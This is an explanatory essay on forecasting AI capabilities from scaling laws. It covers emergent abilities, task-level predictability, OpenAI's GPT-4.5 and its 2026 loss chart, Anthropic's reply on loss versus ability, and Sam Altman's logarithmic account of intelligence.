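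### Sudden jumps and wrong answers

Some researchers doubt that small models contain the information needed for such forecasts. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so extrapolating the smaller models' scores cannot predict it. GPT-3's jump in three-digit addition is an example.

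Schaeffer and two co-authors replied in 2023 that such jumps may come from how the tasks are scored. Scoring may partly explain GPT-3's jump in arithmetic, because only exactly correct answers counted. They argue that the loss on the same tasks falls smoothly as models grow, as summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models*.

Hu and colleagues agree that coarse measurement hides early progress, which is why they allowed so many attempts. But they object that a smoother metric doesn't explain the sudden rise in the metric people care about. This objection is fair for forecasting, since a smooth metric is useful only if one can convert it back into the result of interest. OpenAI's log pass rate can be converted back, at least for the typical problem in a group.

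Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks in which the model has to follow unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. On five of them, even under the finer measurement, performance improved faster and faster relative to the power law, so a forecast from the smallest models would have been too low. The other three were too hard for the smallest models to give usable measurements. The team proved that if each step of a multi-step task follows the law, performance on the whole task should slow down relative to it, which counts against the common explanation that jumps occur because a task needs several reasoning steps. They suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for the same task and that a better one takes over as the model grows. The evidence for this is weak, because although a curve based on the idea fitted well, each test had only 20 questions.

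Multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed the scores of five model families on twelve benchmarks through each step of the calculation. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Comparing that probability with those of the other listed answers reduced the share to about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

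Forecasting a multiple-choice exam score requires forecasting the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the correct one. For example, a larger model might raise the probability of the correct answer from 2% to 4%, but raise that of a wrong answer from 1% to 5%. Its loss on the correct answer would improve, yet it would now pick the wrong one. HumanEval avoids this problem because it has no list of answers to choose from, so OpenAI's success there is weak evidence that it could have forecast an exam score.

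### How many tasks are predictable

Averaging over many tasks removes much of the noise. Gadre and colleagues forecast the average error rate on 17 tasks by predicting loss from compute, then error rate from loss. Using 20 times less compute, they forecast the average for models with 6.9 billion parameters to within 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.9% of the true value, depending on the training data. Their forecasts for single tasks were much less accurate. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, the forecast error rate was off by 26% to 82%.

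The forecast of the average was also less reliable than its 0.05% error suggests. When the team left a model with 1.4 billion parameters out of the fit, the error rose to 10.6%. The team had chosen the 17 tasks from a list of 46 because small models already did clearly better than chance on them.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined all 46 tasks and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped late, fluctuated heavily or showed no trend. The 39% shouldn't be taken as a general rate, because many of the tasks were too hard for such small models. More worryingly, the pattern for the same task could change from one study to another. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, followed a clean trend in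 one team's experiments but rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues'. A developer therefore can't assume that performance on a task is predictable because someone else has predicted it.

None of the 46 tasks required open-ended answers, as Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues point out, so the tasks don't directly test forecasts like OpenAI's for programming. They do show how much the choice of task matters, and OpenAI reported a numerical forecast for only one benchmark.

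Newer methods use more detailed signals than the overall loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a conventional curve. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model predicts each token of an expert's solution. Using this measure to extrapolate accuracy over an 18-fold range of compute roughly halved the error of existing methods.

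Patel and colleagues also used these measurements to rank 18 reasoning models from six families on hard tests. The ranking had an average correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual results, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on web text. Loss is a much better guide when the training data stay the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on evidence that models with the same training data and the same loss have about the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design. This helps a developer who is scaling up one recipe, as OpenAI was with GPT-4, but the relation can fail when the data change.

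### The forecasts OpenAI promised

In 2023 OpenAI said it planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and hoped other developers would do the same. It later promised, in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy on catastrophic risks, to forecast how those risks would develop so that it could prepare safety and security measures in time. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) listed forecasting advanced capabilities among the duties of its preparedness team. Because these are commitments to make forecasts, not forecasts themselves, outsiders can't score them against a result.

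OpenAI came closer to a public forecast in November 2026, when it released loss measurements on its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the company expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. This ties a prediction about abilities to a measurable loss, but it is much less specific than the HumanEval forecast, which gave a number for a fixed set of problems.

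## The record since GPT-4, and Sam Altman's claims about scaling

With GPT-4, OpenAI published charts of its forecasts next to the results. Its next big increase in scale was GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), contains no forecast or loss figure, so outsiders had to rely on what OpenAI's staff told interviewers.

### GPT-4.5

On the day GPT-4.5 launched, Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, asked Chen whether the returns from scale had begun to shrink. Chen answered that "we are seeing the same returns". He said OpenAI predicts a new model's performance from all its earlier models, and that GPT-4.5 had performed as predicted.

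Three members of the GPT-4.5 team later discussed the project with Altman in a recorded talk. They judge a base model, the product of pretraining, by its loss on OpenAI's internal code, because a model that merely memorises better will look smarter if the test text resembles the training data. *GPT 4.5*, a web page of quotations from the talk, includes a joke that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code). One team member said the GPT series has two defining features, that developers can predict the test loss and that lower loss means greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways".

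The team made no comparable claim to have predicted the model's abilities. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-generated notes on the talk, they found nuanced abilities that "were not in anyone's bingo card". They also made changes during the run, some of which helped more than they had expected. A forecast made before the run could not have included those gains, so a match between forecast and result would be harder to interpret.

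The talk also proposed a reason why loss follows a power law, which the 2020 paper had lacked. A few concepts are common in human text and most are rare, with frequencies that themselves follow a power law, so each new batch of text teaches a model fewer new concepts than the last. On this view the scaling laws should "keep going for a long time", although the team said that data had begun to limit its work more than compute did.

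OpenAI's own results show the effect of the extra scale. The table compares GPT-4.5 with its predecessor, GPT-4o, and with o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model. Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer. OpenAI trains them with reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards outputs that score well.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
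| Science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o in every row. Compared with o3-mini, it did far better on factual questions and better on a second coding test, SWE-Lancer Diamond (32.6% to 10.8%), but worse on the science questions, the mathematics and SWE-bench. It cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, against $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. Altman had warned that the model was "giant" and "expensive" and that it "won't crush benchmarks", Quartz reported. About six weeks after the release, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its service for developers.

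The disappointment with GPT-4.5 is weak evidence against the scaling laws. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, points out that people compared GPT-4.5 with the many improved models OpenAI had released since GPT-4, which hid the gain from pretraining alone. To isolate that gain, tmychow fitted benchmark scores against compute for Meta's eight Llama 3 models, which have 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and were released within eight months. GPT-4.5, with an estimated ten times GPT-4's compute, scored on or above the trend. The check is rough, since it relies on estimates of OpenAI's compute and on scores that also reflect later training. Even a model that matches the trend can be poor value if a cheaper way to get the same abilities has appeared.

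### Thirteen base models

In November 2026, Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI base models on a fixed set of the company's code. overfeed.news lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and values below 0.8 for the best recent models. OpenAI says a model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. Losses of 0.99, 0.91 and 0.76 mean that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

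*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, fits two straight lines to the loss over time, which meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate. However, the old rate is an average over uneven progress. Most of the earlier fall came in the single step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes how little separates GPT-4 from GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

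Under standard scaling laws, progress should slow even if compute grows steadily. Suppose compute grows fourfold every year and the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.05. The removable loss then shrinks by about 6.7% a year. If it starts at 0.50, it falls by 0.033 in the first year and by only 0.025 in the fifth. An acceleration therefore means that something besides steady growth in compute contributed.

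The chart plots loss against date, but scaling laws relate loss to compute, so the chart does not show that a scaling law failed. Raschka wished for the same plot with compute on the horizontal axis. Date is a poor substitute for compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI used less compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5 because it had turned to scaling later training stages on a smaller model. Without the compute figures, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the 13 models lie on the curves the company fitted in advance.

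That change of priorities suggests that OpenAI may have postponed scaling up pretraining and then caught up. This probably explains some of the acceleration. One can allow for it by ignoring the smaller models and tracking only the lowest loss reached so far. GPT-4.5's loss was about 0.876, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. The lowest loss therefore fell by 0.034 in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 and by about 0.116 in the next 21 months, so the rate of decline still rose roughly fourfold.

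Assuming the 2020 exponent of 0.050 and no irreducible loss, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken about 37 times GPT-4's compute if methods had not improved. A company of OpenAI's size could plausibly afford that. But the same formula predicts a loss of 0.81 for ten times GPT-4's compute, and GPT-4.5 reached only 0.876. At the slope between those two models, getting to 0.76 would take more than 50,000 times GPT-4's compute. Neither estimate is very reliable, because the slope is based on only two points and the 2020 exponent comes from web text. Still, the second estimate suggests that compute alone is unlikely to explain the fall.

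Better training methods are probably the main cause. Sam McCandlish, a co-author of the 2020 study who is now chief architect at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including ones that pushed the frontier, had each used less than 10^26 operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported the statement. By tmychow's estimates, GPT-4.5 used more than twice that much compute. Magic, a smaller developer, says in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model, one of the leading open ones, with about 50 times less compute. Both cases come from other companies, so they show that such gains were available in 2026, but not that OpenAI's came the same way.

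AI systems may have helped to find the better methods. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027, so AI's largest effect would be still to come. The chart doesn't show how much of the 2026 fall came from people and how much from AI.

Some of the acceleration could also come from how loss is measured. With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, to one with a larger vocabulary. The same file then contains fewer, longer tokens, so the same total loss gives a higher average per token. If OpenAI did not correct for this, as Mowshowitz says some suspect, the chart understates progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The change would not explain a fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

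OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Every model is tested on the same text, so some of the noise cancels, but a small sample can be unrepresentative. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and has objected that newer models train more heavily on code, which would lower their loss especially on code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open reasoning models on code, web text and miscellaneous data. The relationship between loss and ability was nearly the same whichever text was used. This suggests that code is a reasonable test for open models, but OpenAI could settle the question for its own models by publishing the same 13 models' loss on ordinary prose.

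### Equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki in December 2026 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so it doesn't measure whatever that stage adds.

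The table gives the figures that oaoage quotes from Kaplan's article. The ability score is Anthropic's index of a finished model's general capability.

| Model | Loss of the base model | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o in ability, though their losses are almost the same. GPT-4.5 clearly has the lowest loss of the four but ranks third in ability. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's lead to reinforcement learning. Loss figures can't be compared between companies because each company measures loss on its own code.

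Kaplan chose these cases to make a point, so Ivanov's analysis gives a better idea of the average. A linear formula based on the base model's loss and the finished model's release date accounted for 90% of the variation in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of the progress would have happened without any improvement in loss, at least among open models.

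Still, there is good evidence that loss and ability are linked. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared language models' average benchmark scores with how well they compress text, and found an almost linear relation. Compression is another way of expressing loss, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. The paper measures bits per character instead of per token, so that models with different tokenizers can be compared. But it uses benchmark scores as a proxy for intelligence, so the result is about average test performance.

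The 2026 record casts doubt on even the average relation between loss and ability. OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend, while two composite indices of ability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR researchers, who have suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before answering. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. If it is right, big improvements in loss and in a finished model's results can come at different times.

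### Intelligence as a logarithm

Altman has made larger claims about scale than OpenAI's researchers have, and his emphasis has shifted. In April 2023, a month after GPT-4's release, he said at an MIT event that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. He meant parameter counts, which he thought received too much attention. This fits the lesson of Chinchilla that more compute need not mean a proportionally bigger model. His forecast was partly right. OpenAI released only models smaller than GPT-4 for almost two years, by tmychow's account, but it had started work on GPT-4.5 at around the time of his remark.

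In *The Intelligence Age*, a September 2024 essay, Altman wrote that deep learning "got predictably better with scale" and that, to a shocking degree of precision, more compute and data make it better at helping people solve hard problems. Scaling laws do predict loss precisely. But OpenAI had published one set of numerical forecasts for problem solving, covering selected programming tasks, and the wider research found many tasks on which performance scales unpredictably.

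In *Three Observations*, from February 2025, Altman made a more exact claim, that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. He cited scaling laws as support. Those laws are power laws, so deriving a logarithmic relationship from them requires another step.

Let C be compute as a multiple of some starting budget, and leave aside the irreducible loss. The rest of the loss is then its starting value times C^(−α), which one can expand as a series:

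C^(−α) = e^(−α ln C) = 1 − α ln C + (α ln C)²/2 − …

When α ln C is small, the squared and higher terms are tiny, so C^(−α) is close to 1 − α ln C. Loss then falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, by about the same amount for each tenfold increase. The 2020 exponent of 0.050 is small enough that the approximation stays good over a fairly wide range of compute.

| Increase in compute | Loss under the power law | Loss under the logarithm |
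|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.891 | 0.885 |
| 1,000 times | 0.708 | 0.655 |
| 1 million times | 0.501 | 0.309 |
| 1 billion times | 0.355 | −0.036 |

The starting loss in the table is 1. Over a factor of ten in compute, the power law and the logarithm are nearly indistinguishable. Over a factor of a thousand, the logarithm overstates the improvement by about a fifth, and at around 485 million times the starting compute it predicts a loss of zero, which no real loss can reach. An irreducible loss doesn't affect this comparison, but it does limit the total improvement.

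To infer intelligence from loss, we have to assume a way to measure intelligence, and that choice determines how intelligence grows with compute. If intelligence is a fixed amount minus the loss, it grows roughly as the log of compute over a limited range. If it is minus the log of the removable loss, the power law implies that it grows exactly as the log of compute at every scale. If it is one divided by the removable loss, it grows as a power of compute and doubles with every millionfold increase in compute. All three measures rank base models in the same order, so we cannot use the loss data to choose between them.

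Altman's formula has one advantage over loss as a measure. It counts the resources used to run a model as well as those used to train it, so o3's lead over GPT-4.5 does not contradict it. But the pretraining laws therefore support only part of the formula. It also has to assume that methods stay fixed, because Magic's model and DeepSeek's reached the same level at very different costs.

In *The Scaling Paradox*, a January 2025 essay, Ord objected to the enthusiasm about scaling. He accepted the curves, but needing a million times the compute to halve the loss looks to him like brute force with steeply diminishing returns. Altman's claim that intelligence is the log of resources also implies diminishing returns, because each equal step in intelligence would multiply the resources needed by the same factor.

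*Three Observations* contains an answer to Ord, though Altman wasn't replying to him. Altman claimed that the value of linearly increasing intelligence grows faster than exponentially, so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. If that premise is true, the conclusion follows, since exponentially rising spending pays off when value rises even faster. But the premise is a claim about economics, and scaling laws are not evidence for or against it. GPT-4.5 is a small counterexample, because its improvement over GPT-4o did not justify ten to fifteen times the price for most uses.

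Ord's yardstick of halving the loss also has a weakness, because much smaller reductions can matter a great deal. OpenAI's models went from GPT-4's level to groundbreaking mathematics while the loss fell by about 16%. Altman also observes in his essay that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. Neither point shows that value will keep growing faster than cost, but together they make the millionfold cost of halving the loss a poor guide to what useful progress costs.

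Altman's later remarks rely more on achievements than on scaling curves. Speaking at Stanford after an OpenAI model had disproved a mathematical conjecture, he called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He took the disproof as evidence that such models can find new knowledge, but conceded that they seem much worse than people at very long tasks that need good judgement. The disproof is evidence against critics who thought language models could never do such a thing, but it is little evidence about whether anyone could have forecast it from a loss curve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

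When Pachocki published that chart, Altman called it the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and hoped the field would agree on common limits. A limit on loss would treat loss as a measure of what models can do, and Kaplan's figures show where that measure fails. As 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains, such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Ivanov calculates that, if closed models behave like open ones, capping loss could at most halve the pace of progress.
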